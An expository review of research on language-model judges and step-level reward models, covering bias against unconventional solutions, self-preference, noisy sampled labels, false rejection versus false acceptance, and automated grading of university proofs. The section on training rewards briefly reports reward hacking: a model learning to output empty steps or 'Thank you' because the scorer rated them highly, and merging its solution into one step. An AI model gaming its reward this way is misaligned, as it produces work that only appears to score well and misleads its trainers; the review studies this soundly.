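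A reference solution improved the marking of both kinds of solution, but the conventional reference helped much more with conventional ones. Li and colleagues say that it amplifies the bias, and it did widen the gap between the two kinds, from 9.5 points to 22.2 for GPT-4o. But all five larger models also marked the alternative solutions 5 to 12 points more accurately with the conventional reference than with none. On these figures, removing the reference would narrow the gap by making the marking of both kinds worse.

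The very good results with a matching reference come partly from the study's design. The team made each faulty solution by inserting an error into a correct one, then used the correct one as the reference. A judge could find the error by looking for where the two nearly identical texts differed.

The proposed remedy is more realistic. A model turns each step of the submitted solution into a question, answers those questions from the original problem, and uses its answers as the reference, so the reference follows the student's route. Combined with written reasoning, this cut the average gap for the five larger models from 8.0 to 3.5 points and raised their accuracy on alternative solutions from about 46% to 65%. Written reasoning alone reduced the gap only to 6.1 points. Current judges usually reason at length, so their gap may be smaller than the original, but it probably hasn't vanished.

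### Do judges favour familiar text?

Li and colleagues also measured how probable each solution was under the open models, averaging over its tokens so that long solutions were not at a disadvantage. Alternative solutions were generally less probable, and judges were less accurate on less probable solutions. The team concludes that judges mark alternative solutions less accurately because they understand them less well.

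That is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it. The alternative solution to the voting problem uses ratios and fractions where the conventional one counts people, so it may be harder to follow as well as less common. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, so the models may well have seen its standard solutions in training.

The idea that judges favour probable text comes from earlier research on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own writing too highly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which people had compared replies from two chatbots. When people preferred GPT-4's reply to another model's, GPT-4 also chose its own reply 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's reply, GPT-4 chose that reply only 42.5% of the time. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred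 the reply that gave only a list, while GPT-4 chose its own, which began with an explanation that a language model cannot see physical objects.

Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they tested the explanation on open models. Most of these models favoured the less surprising of two replies more strongly than people did. This preference was about equally strong whether or not the model had written one of the replies. A model's own writing is usually unsurprising to it, so self-preference might just be a preference for familiar text.

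Later experiments suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check. When its own programs failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly judged that they would pass 38% of the time, compared with about 2% for programs by unrelated models. A strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but a large difference remained when they compared GPT-5 with models of similar ability.

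The team also looked separately at the quarter of programs that were least surprising to each open model. Among these, the open models were 1.48 times as likely to wrongly mark a test as passed for their own programs as for other models' programs. The ratio was 1.03 for answers to medical questions and 0.94 for simple formatting instructions, so in those two areas little or no self-preference remained that familiarity could not explain. All these ratios concern false acceptances. The experiment did not test whether a judge that is too generous to familiar work is also too harsh on unfamiliar work.

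Familiarity can also involve more than the probability of the words. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that self-preference depends on both the style of a response and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge chose between answers in different languages. Its preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge favoured some languages over others.

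## Reward models that score each step of reasoning

A process reward model, or step scorer, reads a solution from the top and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. They then train it on steps that carry a label of 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong), penalising each score $r$ by its distance from the label $y$:

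$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

The scorer learns what counts as an error from its labels, so if valid but unusual steps are often labeled 0, it will learn to reject them.

### Human labels and sampled labels

The early labels came from people. In 2023, OpenAI published PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of mathematics solutions written by models. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, count 73.1% of its steps as correct but only 14.2% of its complete solutions, because one incorrect step makes the whole solution incorrect.

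Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to do without them. The most common method, which Math-Shepherd made popular in 2024, needs only the final answer to each problem. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used it. The team cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it eight times, and compared the final answers with the correct one. They labelled the step "correct" if at least one answer was right and "wrong" if none were. When a step was wrong, they dropped everything after it from the training data.

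Such a label measures whether the sampling model can get from this step to the right answer, which is not the same as whether the step is valid. Suppose the model succeeds from a certain step with probability $s$. Then $K$ attempts all fail with probability

$$(1-s)^K$$

If a step is valid but unusual, and the model succeeds from it only one time in ten, all eight attempts will fail and the step will be labelled "wrong" with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. That probability is 0.4% if the model succeeds half the time, and 85% if it succeeds one time in fifty. Reducing the 43% to below 5% would take 29 attempts per step. Even eight attempts take a lot of compute. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used about 23,000 GPU-hours to label roughly a million steps with eight attempts each.

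The same formula applies to invalid steps. If a step is wrong but the model corrects the mistake one time in ten, the step gets the label "correct" 57% of the time. A valid step that the model rarely continues correctly can therefore be as likely to get that label as an invalid step that the model sometimes corrects.

Requiring more successes causes the rule to label more valid but unusual steps as wrong. If the rule required two right answers out of eight, it would label the valid step in the example wrong 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one to seven successes and found that their scorers got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend accepting a step after a single success.

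Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared sampled labels with the human labels in part of PRM800K. Between 61% and 67% agreed, depending on the sampling model. If that part has the same share of correct steps as the whole dataset, labeling every step correct would have matched the human labels more often. Larger sampling models were no more accurate than smaller ones, perhaps because a strong model recovers from a wrong step more often. Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions, and the labels matched on 79% of steps. Where the labels differ, one must be wrong, so the models' average error rate is at least 10%. Agreement was lower on longer solutions.

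Xie and colleagues give an example in which a scorer trained this way gave a low score to a step they consider correct. The problem is to subtract $212_3$ from $2121_3$, both in base 3. The solution converts the numbers to 70 and 23, subtracts to get 47, and converts back to $1202_3$, which is right. The scorer gave the conversion to 70 a score of 90.8 out of 100, but gave the conversion to 23 only 40.3. Xie and colleagues attribute the low score to noisy labels. As printed, though, the conversion to 23 has $2\times3^2 + 1\times3 + 1$, where the last term should be 2, and then continues with the correct numbers. This slip may explain the low score, although few examiners would fail the step for it. The same scorer gave 88.9 to a step that treated 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37).

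### How many correct solutions the scorers reject

ProcessBench is a more systematic test that uses human-labeled mathematics solutions. A scorer must find the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none.

Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on different kinds of labels and tested them on four sets of problems, from school exercises (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The table shows the scorers' false-rejection rates, calculated from their accuracy on fully correct solutions. The last column gives the share of faulty olympiad solutions in which the scorer found the first error.

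| Source of the step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Errors found, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions, Math-Shepherd data | 4.1% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Sampled completions, Qwen team's data | 8.8% | 28.1% | 58.7% | 45.6% | 12.7% |
| Language model judge, Qwen team's data | 1.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 24.7% |
| People (PRM800K) | 4.7% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 13.7% | 35.7% |

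The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differed, not the solutions. With sampled labels, the scorer rejected more than half of the correct olympiad solutions. With labels from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged each step directly, it rejected about 3% and also found more errors. The sampled labels therefore made the scorer both stricter and worse at telling right from wrong. The judging model may have been stronger than the models that did the sampling, which would explain part of the gap.

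Sampled labels don't always produce a scorer that rejects many correct solutions. Math-Shepherd's labels also come from sampling, yet the scorer in the top row, trained on them, rejected only 6.2% of the correct olympiad solutions. That rate is low because the scorer rejected very little overall, and it missed more than nine tenths of the errors. Sampled labels include both correct steps marked wrong and wrong steps marked correct, and which mistake is more common seems to depend on the problems and on the models that do the sampling.

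It is also unclear how many of the rejected solutions were unconventional. False rejections were most common on competition problems, which fits the calculation above, since a model often fails to finish a hard problem even when it continues from an ordinary step. As in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, difficulty and unfamiliarity are hard to separate.

To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the sampled labels and the judging model agreed on where its first error was, which left about 40% of the data. The team's released 7-billion-parameter scorer, trained on the filtered data, rejects 14.5% of the correct olympiad solutions and finds 55.7% of the errors. The filter probably removes many solutions in which valid but unusual steps were labeled as errors, but this leaves few examples from which the scorer could learn that such steps are acceptable.

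Xie and colleagues tried to correct the labels instead. They first used a language model to find completions that reached the right answer only by repairing the step being labelled, and stopped counting these as successes. They then trained a scorer, replaced any label that its prediction strongly contradicted, and repeated the process. The overall ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 57.4. They present the second stage as a fix for false rejections in particular, but the scorer accepted 60.1% of the correct olympiad solutions before the two corrections and 60.5% after them. Nearly all of the improvement on these problems came from finding more errors. This is perhaps to be expected, because a scorer trained on labels that wrongly reject a kind of step will tend to reject it too, and so is unlikely to correct those labels.

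Prompting a general reasoning model to act as a judge is an alternative to improving the labels. Zhang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, which rejected 4.4% of the correct olympiad solutions and found 80.2% of the errors. Automatic step labels, however, remain unreliable. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on them again did very badly on ProcessBench.

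### Valid steps after a mistake

Many current models reason at length, make mistakes and correct them. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 = 54, adds 6 to get 60, then notices that 7 × 8 is 56 and corrects the answer to 62. The first two steps are wrong and the last is right. Conventional training data for reward models stop at the first wrong step, so they contain no examples of a valid step that follows a mistake.

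Yang and colleagues tested three public scorers on solutions that all ended in the right answer. Some contained no errors, and others contained errors that the solver had corrected. Qwen's scorer accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. Skywork's accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd's accepted 79% and 27%.

Some of these rejections result from how the system combines step scores, not from a clear mistake by the scorer. Solutions that correct their own errors still contain wrong steps, which should get low scores. Many systems rate the whole solution by its lowest step score or by the product of all the scores, so one wrong step gives it a low rating even when a later step fixes the error.

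The team's own method labels each step based on the steps before it. A step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. OpenAI's o1 applied these rules, and human checkers agreed with 96.3% of its labels. The resulting scorer rejected about 19% of correct steps in long solutions, compared with 62% for Math-Shepherd's scorer and 65% for Skywork's. Qwen's scorer rejected only 3%, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong.

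In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, presented at the EACL conference, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) had seven models write five candidates for each reasoning step and continue from the one that Qwen's scorer rated highest. Accuracy rose by as much as 75% in relative terms for standard mathematics models, but it did not improve for the three models that reason at length, and in the worst case it fell by 14%.

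Dontsov and colleagues attribute the failure to style. They broke the scorer's internal activity down into 32,768 features and found 50 that reliably responded more to text from the reasoning models. Forty of these tracked formatting, such as spacing and special characters, and the other ten tracked mathematical content. But the team selected the features for telling apart two kinds of text that obviously differ in formatting, so this split does not mean that formatting accounts for 80% of what determines a score.

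Their other evidence is stronger. For text from reasoning models, a simple formula could predict much of the final score from the scorer's second layer, before the scorer could have analyzed much of the mathematics. For standard solutions, the formula could do this only from the later layers. Still, the study tested a single scorer and did not count false rejections. It also treated each blank line as the end of a step. Yang and colleagues warn that this can break up a connected thought, so the scorer may often have been judging fragments.

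### Do step scorers prefer familiar patterns?

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang et al., AAAI 2026) concludes that step scorers prefer responses with similar underlying reasoning patterns. The researchers trained one scorer on mathematics and another on programming, and had each choose among a model's responses in its own subject. They then measured how similarly a reference model's internal weights reacted to the mathematics and programming responses. The similarity was 30.95 for the chosen responses and 26.75 without any selection.

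This is weak evidence of a bias against unconventional reasoning. Good solutions in the two subjects may resemble each other because they are good, and the measurement compares the responses with each other, not with the scorers' training data. It involves four numbers from one model, none of which is a rejection rate. In the paper's one illustration, the scorer gave higher marks to responses that included rethinking, which other scorers had trouble with.

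There is also direct evidence that step scorers can accept correct solutions that take a different route. *PRMBench*, a benchmark of step scorers by Song, Su and colleagues (2025), includes 165 cases in which a different model solved a problem correctly in its own way. Fourteen public scorers averaged 95.3 out of 100 on these cases, and Qwen's reached 99.7. Most of the scorers tended to accept too much.

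But the benchmark scores steps individually, and these solutions average 14 steps. If a scorer accepted each valid step independently with a 95.3% chance, it would accept every step of a 14-step solution only about half the time. At 99.7%, it would do so 96% of the time. Rejections probably cluster in a few solutions, so the average scorer should do better than half. The alternative solutions are also whatever another language model wrote, and many may be quite conventional.

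Scorers also differ widely in how many correct steps they accept. On *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), which covers six patterns of reasoning, Skywork's scorer accepted 22.7% of correct steps, while Qwen's accepted 90.8%. *Socratic-PRMBench* suggests that existing training data may cover some of the patterns poorly.

### Is a false rejection the cheaper mistake?

Agrawal and colleagues argue that developers should worry much more about false acceptances. They consider best-of-N selection, in which a model writes $N$ solutions, a judge accepts or rejects each one, and the system picks at random among those accepted. Let $p$ be the chance that a solution is correct, $a$ the judge's false-rejection rate, and $c$ its false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts.

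With no false rejections, the chance of ending up with a correct solution approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,c}$$

as $N$ grows. This is below 1 whenever $c$ is above zero, and no amount of sampling will raise it, because extra samples bring in extra wrong solutions that the judge accepts. If there are no false acceptances instead, the chance of having at least one accepted solution, which must be correct, is

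$$1 - \big(1 - p(1-a)\big)^N$$

This approaches 1 as long as the judge accepts some correct solutions. So false acceptances limit quality, and false rejections only cost more samples.

The mathematics is right, but each half of the argument sets the other error to zero. When both are present, the limit is

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)\,c}$$

which does depend on the false-rejection rate. The table works this out for a problem that the model solves in 20% of attempts.

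| False-rejection rate | Samples needed for a 95% chance of an accepted correct solution | Highest possible accuracy if the judge accepts 10% of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 71% |
| 50% | 29 | 56% |
| 90% | 149 | 20% |
| 100% | no number is enough | 0% |

The outcome depends on the ratio of $1-a$, the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, to $c$, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Halving $1-a$ does as much harm as doubling $c$. The argument therefore holds up well for a judge that already rejects few correct solutions. If $a$ rises from 4% to 13%, $1-a$ falls by less than a tenth, while cutting $c$ by a third raises the ratio by half.

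Agrawal and colleagues made roughly this trade. Their method, PRISM, trains the scorer to rank a right next step above a wrong one for the same partial solution. On *PRMBench*, it reduced the share of wrong steps that Qwen's scorer accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. If those rates held for whole solutions and half of the solutions were correct, the limit would rise from 58% to 65%. Best-of-N selection and step-by-step search also improved in their experiments.

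The trade-off looks less attractive on ProcessBench. If the columns mean what the Qwen team's figures for the same scorer imply, PRISM's false-rejection rate rose from 8.9% to 18.0% on MATH and from 14.5% to 27.4% on OlympiadBench. PRISM found more errors, but its combined score was slightly lower on both subsets.

The way PRISM produces wrong steps may make it particularly likely to penalize unconventional work. To get enough wrong steps without new human labels, the method takes a later step from the same solution and presents it as a bad continuation of the current one. In the paper's example, writing down the root of a quadratic equation before the intermediate simplifications counts as an error, even though the root is right and an able student might skip the same lines of algebra.

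The argument has a more serious weakness when the false-rejection rate differs between problems. The formula applies to one problem at a time and assumes that the judge accepts at least some correct solutions to that problem. Suppose a judge accepts every correct solution to 90 problems but rejects every correct solution to another ten, because they all use a method it doesn't recognise. Its average false-rejection rate is 10%, but extra samples are useless on those ten problems. If the judge accepts even 1% of wrong solutions to them, extra samples do harm, because the judge will eventually accept a wrong solution while rejecting every correct one.

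Figures from Xu and colleagues imply that early in training, a rule-based checker rejected every attempt on roughly 15% of questions even though some of the attempts were correct. It usually rejected the correct attempts for the form of their answers rather than their method. But samples from one model also tend to share habits of reasoning, so a judge that rejects one for an unusual approach will probably reject the others.

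The harm from a false rejection depends on how a system uses the scores. Step scorers usually rank solutions instead of passing or failing them, so a correct solution with a low score can still win if the rest score lower. This may be why false rejections did little visible damage in Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 test, where the scorer trained on sampled labels chose the right answer 65.9% of the time and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. A majority vote beat both, at 66.2%. In step-by-step search, however, one rejection can be final, because a system that drops a valid opening step never generates the solutions that would have followed from it.

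### When the score is a training reward

Best-of-N selection leaves the model that writes the solutions unchanged, so a rejected method will turn up again in the next batch. Training changes the model and makes rejected methods less likely to appear. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, and four attempts are correct and conventional, one is correct but unusual, and three are wrong. If the judge gives the four conventional solutions a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the average reward is 0.5. The unusual solution falls as far below that average as the three wrong ones, so training discourages it as strongly.

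A standard formula, which Agrawal and colleagues use to show the danger of false acceptances, also gives the size of this effect. If training maximises the reward while a penalty of strength $\tau$ holds the model close to its starting point, the trained model produces a response $y$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original probability and $r$ the average reward. Take a model that uses an unusual method in 10% of its correct solutions, and a judge that rejects 40% of those and 1% of the rest. With $\tau = 0.2$, the unusual share falls from 10% to 1.6%. If the judge rejects all of them, it falls below 0.1%.

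That undermines the claim that false rejections only waste samples. Suppose the model is later given a problem that only the unusual method can solve. If it used the method in 10% of attempts, 29 samples would give a 95% chance of using it at least once. At 1.6%, it would need about 190. The judge's mistakes in training have made correct solutions rarer, and a better judge at the selection stage cannot choose a correct solution if the model has not written one.

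The evidence that rewards drive out valid methods of reasoning is indirect. The nearest case is the model in Gupta and Joshi's survey that switched to Chinese to satisfy its checker, but that concerned the language of the answer, not the argument. Most of the documented failures with step scorers involve rewards for the wrong thing. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of calculating step rewards penalised responses with more steps, and the model ended up putting its entire solution into one very long step. The reward had driven out a legitimate way of writing, which was to use separate steps. In another run, the model learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing, because the scorer gave these empty steps high marks. Adding a check of the final answer helped with this second failure.

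*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found something similar in a very small model. When step scores were the only reward, 22% of the model's chains of reasoning were valid, compared with 60% when the final answer supplied a tenth of the reward. Neither experiment measured how many different valid methods its model used before and after training, a comparison that would settle the question.

Final accuracy is a poor substitute for that figure. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with their scorer, PRISM, and again with the original one. The PRISM-trained model scored 42.5% against 31.2% on GSM8K, but 4.0% against 5.0% on olympiad problems. A scorer that discourages unusual methods could produce gains on routine problems and losses on hard ones, but the olympiad difference amounts to a handful of problems and could be due to chance. Qwen models are also an unreliable test of reward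 quality. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites experiments in which Qwen's mathematics models improved substantially even when the rewards were random or wrong, while Llama and OLMo models did not.

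## Written proofs in university mathematics

Many university mathematics problems state the conclusion and ask for a proof, so a judge has no final answer to check and must mark the argument itself. *QEDBENCH*, published in 2026 by a Yale-led group, tests automated judges on such proofs.

### Seven judges and 48 experts

The benchmark has 272 problems at late undergraduate and early graduate level, in ten subjects ranging from differential equations to graph theory. Five models attempted each problem, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training gave each proof a mark of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A mark of 0.9 allows one small oversight, such as a missing edge case, and anything lower is a fail. The experts were told to give full marks to any complete proof, even if it took a different approach from the reference solution.

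Seven models then marked the same proofs with two rubrics. The expert rubric, which the human markers also used, allows standard graduate-level theorems. The course rubric is designed to penalise one kind of unconventional route, the use of advanced theorems without deriving them. The table compares three judges with the experts' verdicts. The figures marked "about" are calculated from each judge's overall pass rate.

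| Judge | False rejections: expert rubric | False acceptances: expert rubric | False rejections: course rubric | False acceptances: course rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.3% | 39.6% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 9% | 38.0% | 11.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 2% | 74.8% | 3.4% | 72.1% |

With the course rubric, the other four judges rejected between 6% and 10% of the sound proofs and accepted between 39% and 60% of the flawed ones. Leniency is clearly the main problem. GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.25 or 0.5 to submissions that contained only the question and an error message. But false rejections are not negligible. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, so with the expert rubric about 30% of DeepSeek-V3's rejections were of proofs that the experts had passed.

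The direction of the errors also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama's average mark was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low. *QEDBENCH* suggests that human markers accept unstated steps in routine integrals and the judges do not. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the sample seems small, since only six of the 214 problems checked for published solutions were in complex analysis.

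### A task that was partly false

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables that join several towns at the lowest total price. Sometimes several sets tie for cheapest. One *QEDBENCH* problem was to prove that a network has only one minimum spanning tree if and only if two properties hold. This claim is false because, although the two properties guarantee a single minimum spanning tree, some networks have only one without having both properties.

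Properties of this sort usually rule out ties. A natural candidate is that, for every division of the towns into two groups, exactly one link between the groups is cheapest. But the tree can be unique without this property. If the only possible links among three towns are A–B and B–C, and each costs 1, the company must build both, so there is only one plan. Yet when B forms one group and A and C the other, the two links tie for cheapest.

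One solver gave a valid counterexample to the first property and lost marks for it. DeepSeek-V3 gave the solution 0.75, a fail, because it "fails to address the problem as stated, instead refuting it". Gemini 3 Pro called the solver's insight superior to the flawed problem but still deducted marks for not proving the claim, giving it 0.9, a pass. Both judges gave the wording of the task more weight than the mathematics, much as the Durham models did with false model solutions.

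The judges had to return a score before they wrote any explanation, though, so the explanation may not give the real reason for the deduction. The solution also seems to contain a serious mistake. DeepSeek-V3 praised it for showing that the second property alone is equivalent to having a single tree. When GPT-5 Pro made the same claim, a human expert called it false and gave the solution 0.25.

A solver could also fall into this with another natural candidate, which requires every closed loop to have a single most expensive link. In a network of four towns, links A–B, A–D and D–C cost 1, while A–C and B–C cost 5. The three cheap links form the only cheapest tree, but the loop through A, B and C has two links tied at 5.

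If the expert was right, the two judges deducted marks for something the solver got right, missed what was wrong, and gave totals that were too high. Their reasoning is a good example of how a judge can penalise an unexpected conclusion, but their marks are not good evidence of a false rejection.

### A false statement with one exception

*QEDBENCH* also describes an algebra problem in which the judges seem to have made the opposite mistake. Human experts gave solutions 0 or 0.25 because the statement to be proved was wrong and the solvers had not noticed. Nearly every automated judge gave 0.9.

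The judges' comments describe the problem in enough detail to check it. It concerns $K[x,y]$, the polynomials in two variables, with every multiple of a chosen polynomial $p$ counted as zero. The task is to prove that the resulting system is an integral domain exactly when $p$ is irreducible. In an integral domain, two nonzero elements never multiply to zero, and an irreducible polynomial is one that cannot be split into simpler factors.

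For almost every $p$, this is a standard theorem. If $p = x^2 - y^2$, for instance, then

$$(x-y)(x+y) = p = 0$$

although neither factor is zero, so the system is not an integral domain. If $p$ is irreducible and a product $fg$ is a multiple of $p$, unique factorisation means that $p$ must divide $f$ or $g$, so one of the two already counted as zero. The exception is $p = 0$. In that case nothing new counts as zero, and the ordinary polynomials form an integral domain, but by convention 0 is not irreducible.

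If this is the statement the experts marked, adding the word "nonzero" would make it true. Several judges pointed out that the proofs should have dealt with the zero case and took off a tenth, as the rubric prescribes for a small missing edge case. A strict examiner can insist that a statement with one exception is false, but it is hard to agree with *QEDBENCH* that the judges were completely blind to the problem.

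The judges missed one real error. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's solution claimed that $K[x,y]$ is a principal ideal domain, which it is not. The proof only needs unique factorisation, which holds, so the error is easy to fix. But six judges gave the solution 0.9 without mentioning the false claim.

### How strict should the human marker be?

Other marks in the benchmark look severe too. One problem asks for a proof that polynomials with integer coefficients and polynomials with real coefficients form rings with different structures. All five solutions received 0.75, though the marker called GPT-5 Pro's the best and another "basically correct". The marker's complaints about GPT-5 Pro's solution included some unnecessary steps and a missing reference for the fact that the real numbers are uncountable, which is in any textbook on the subject. A judge that passed this proof would count as too lenient,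 so some of the leniency in the table may reflect strict human marking. *QEDBENCH* acknowledges that its marks may undercount valid non-standard proofs.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used written rules to try to stop judges from marking correct but unconventional proofs as wrong. They collected 5,062 proofs that language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, about 16% of them at undergraduate level. Thirteen people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or nearly been selected for it, marked each proof as correct or incorrect.

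Markers had to accept any proof that would earn at least five points out of seven in a competition. A proof could therefore contain a small, easily fixed calculation error, omit an easily settled edge case, or skip a step that needed little work. It could also cite any theorem well known enough to have a Wikipedia article. Markers had to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it was not, left out heavy algebra, or generalised from a pattern without proving it. Under these rules, some of the algebra proofs that scored 0 in the Yale benchmark might well have passed.

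Markers could also flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs, or abstain if they lacked the expertise or found the solution too complex or convoluted. Allowing abstention is sensible because forced guesses would put bad labels into the data. But it probably removes some of the most unconventional proofs, so a judge that does well on the remaining proofs may not be able to handle the excluded ones.

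Two people marked about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each marker makes mistakes at a rate $e$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.904$$

This gives an error rate of about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one marker had overlooked a flaw, which suggests that the markers erred more often by accepting flawed proofs than by rejecting valid ones. However, if two markers reject the same strange but valid argument, the formula misses the error and treats their agreement as evidence that the verdict is right.

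GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, about as often as two people agreed with each other, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's matched on 85.4%. On 560 proofs from an undergraduate competition, agreement fell to 83.6% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both false rejections and false acceptances lower agreement, so these percentages don't show which kind of error increased.

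### What a marking scheme changes

Adding the official solution hardly changed the judges' accuracy in the experiments by Dekoninck and colleagues. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.0%, and none of the eight judges' accuracy changed by more than five points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, from October 2025, found a much larger effect when judges had to award marks from 0 to 7 instead of a pass or a fail. Five experts marked its 435 proofs, which three models wrote for 145 problems from six competitions.

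Each judge worked with no extra material, with the reference solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions. The table gives the average error in points, then the average bias in brackets. A positive bias means the judge's marks were too high on average.

| Judge | Nothing extra | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
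| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

The marking scheme helped far more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 gave poor proofs 1.7 points too many on average. The added material corrected this and raised o3's marks for good proofs by 0.8 points. Here, comparing proofs with a known solution did not make the judge harsher on good proofs overall.

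Part of the improvement comes from the design, because the human experts had marked with the same schemes. When o3 used a different scheme for the same problem, its marks moved further from theirs. The schemes also favoured the official solution; one of the specialists who reviewed them noted that they tended to give partial credit for its steps. For one problem, the competition's own scheme instead gave credit based on the strength of the bound a contestant proved, whatever the method.

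The team also varied how literally the judges had to apply the scheme. A flexible instruction allowed them to match valid alternatives to equivalent points in the scheme, and a strict one told them to penalise any deviation. Under the strict instruction, o3's bias fell from almost zero to −0.30, and its average error grew from 0.96 to 1.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error shrank, because its marks had been too high and the strict instruction lowered them. But both models became worse at ranking the proofs of a given problem, so strictness doesn't seem to have helped Gemini recognise good work.

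The best version, ProofGrader, combines five runs of o3 with the reference solution, the marking scheme and the flexible instruction. When its marks were far from the experts', they were too low about as often as too high. The marks that were too low typically came from requiring too much detail, counting one flaw twice, or penalising an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, as with the DeepSeek solution that began with wrong equations and then started again.

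Human graders can react the same way. An expert in the Yale study gave a Gemini proof a score of 0.25 because unfinished calculations and backtracking made it hard to follow. That may have been fair, since a written proof is supposed to convince a reader. But a judge that only has to decide whether the theorem has been proved should ignore an attempt the solver has clearly abandoned.

### Checking every inference by program

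Formal proof checking avoids most of these arguments about strictness. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author states the theorem formally and writes the proof in the same language. A program then checks that every inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already checked. It doesn't need a reference solution or marking scheme, so it accepts a correct new proof as readily as the textbook one.

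However, Lean rejects a proof that skips an easy step until someone fills it in, whereas the rules of Dekoninck and colleagues would allow the omission. An ordinary written proof must also be translated into Lean first, which was a serious obstacle in 2025. On a set of 114 undergraduate competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83%, while the best specialised model for formal proofs solved fewer than 19%.

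Formal checking is especially useful when a conclusion is unexpected. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports on an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released that month. It settles the exponent of matrix multiplication. The exponent measures how the work of multiplying two large $n \times n$ tables of numbers grows with $n$. The school method takes about $n^3$ operations, and decades of research had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's proof establishes that it is exactly 9/4, so doubling $n$ multiplies the work by

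$$2^{9/4} \approx 4.76$$

compared with 8 for the school method and 4 if the exponent had been 2.

According to Maier, OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved that part again. The November paper adds the more surprising result that no method can do better, and formalises the exponent in Lean. Lean's verdict doesn't depend on what anyone expected, but a judge that relied on expert opinion might well have taken this conclusion as a sign of an error in the proof.

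However, Lean only verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians mean. In this case, the definitions must specify which operations count and cover every possible method of multiplication. If they covered only one family of methods, the result would be much weaker, but Lean would still accept the proof. The *QEDBENCH* team decided against formal checking partly because a model can produce a valid proof of a statement that is weaker than the intended one or subtly different, and only an expert is likely to notice.

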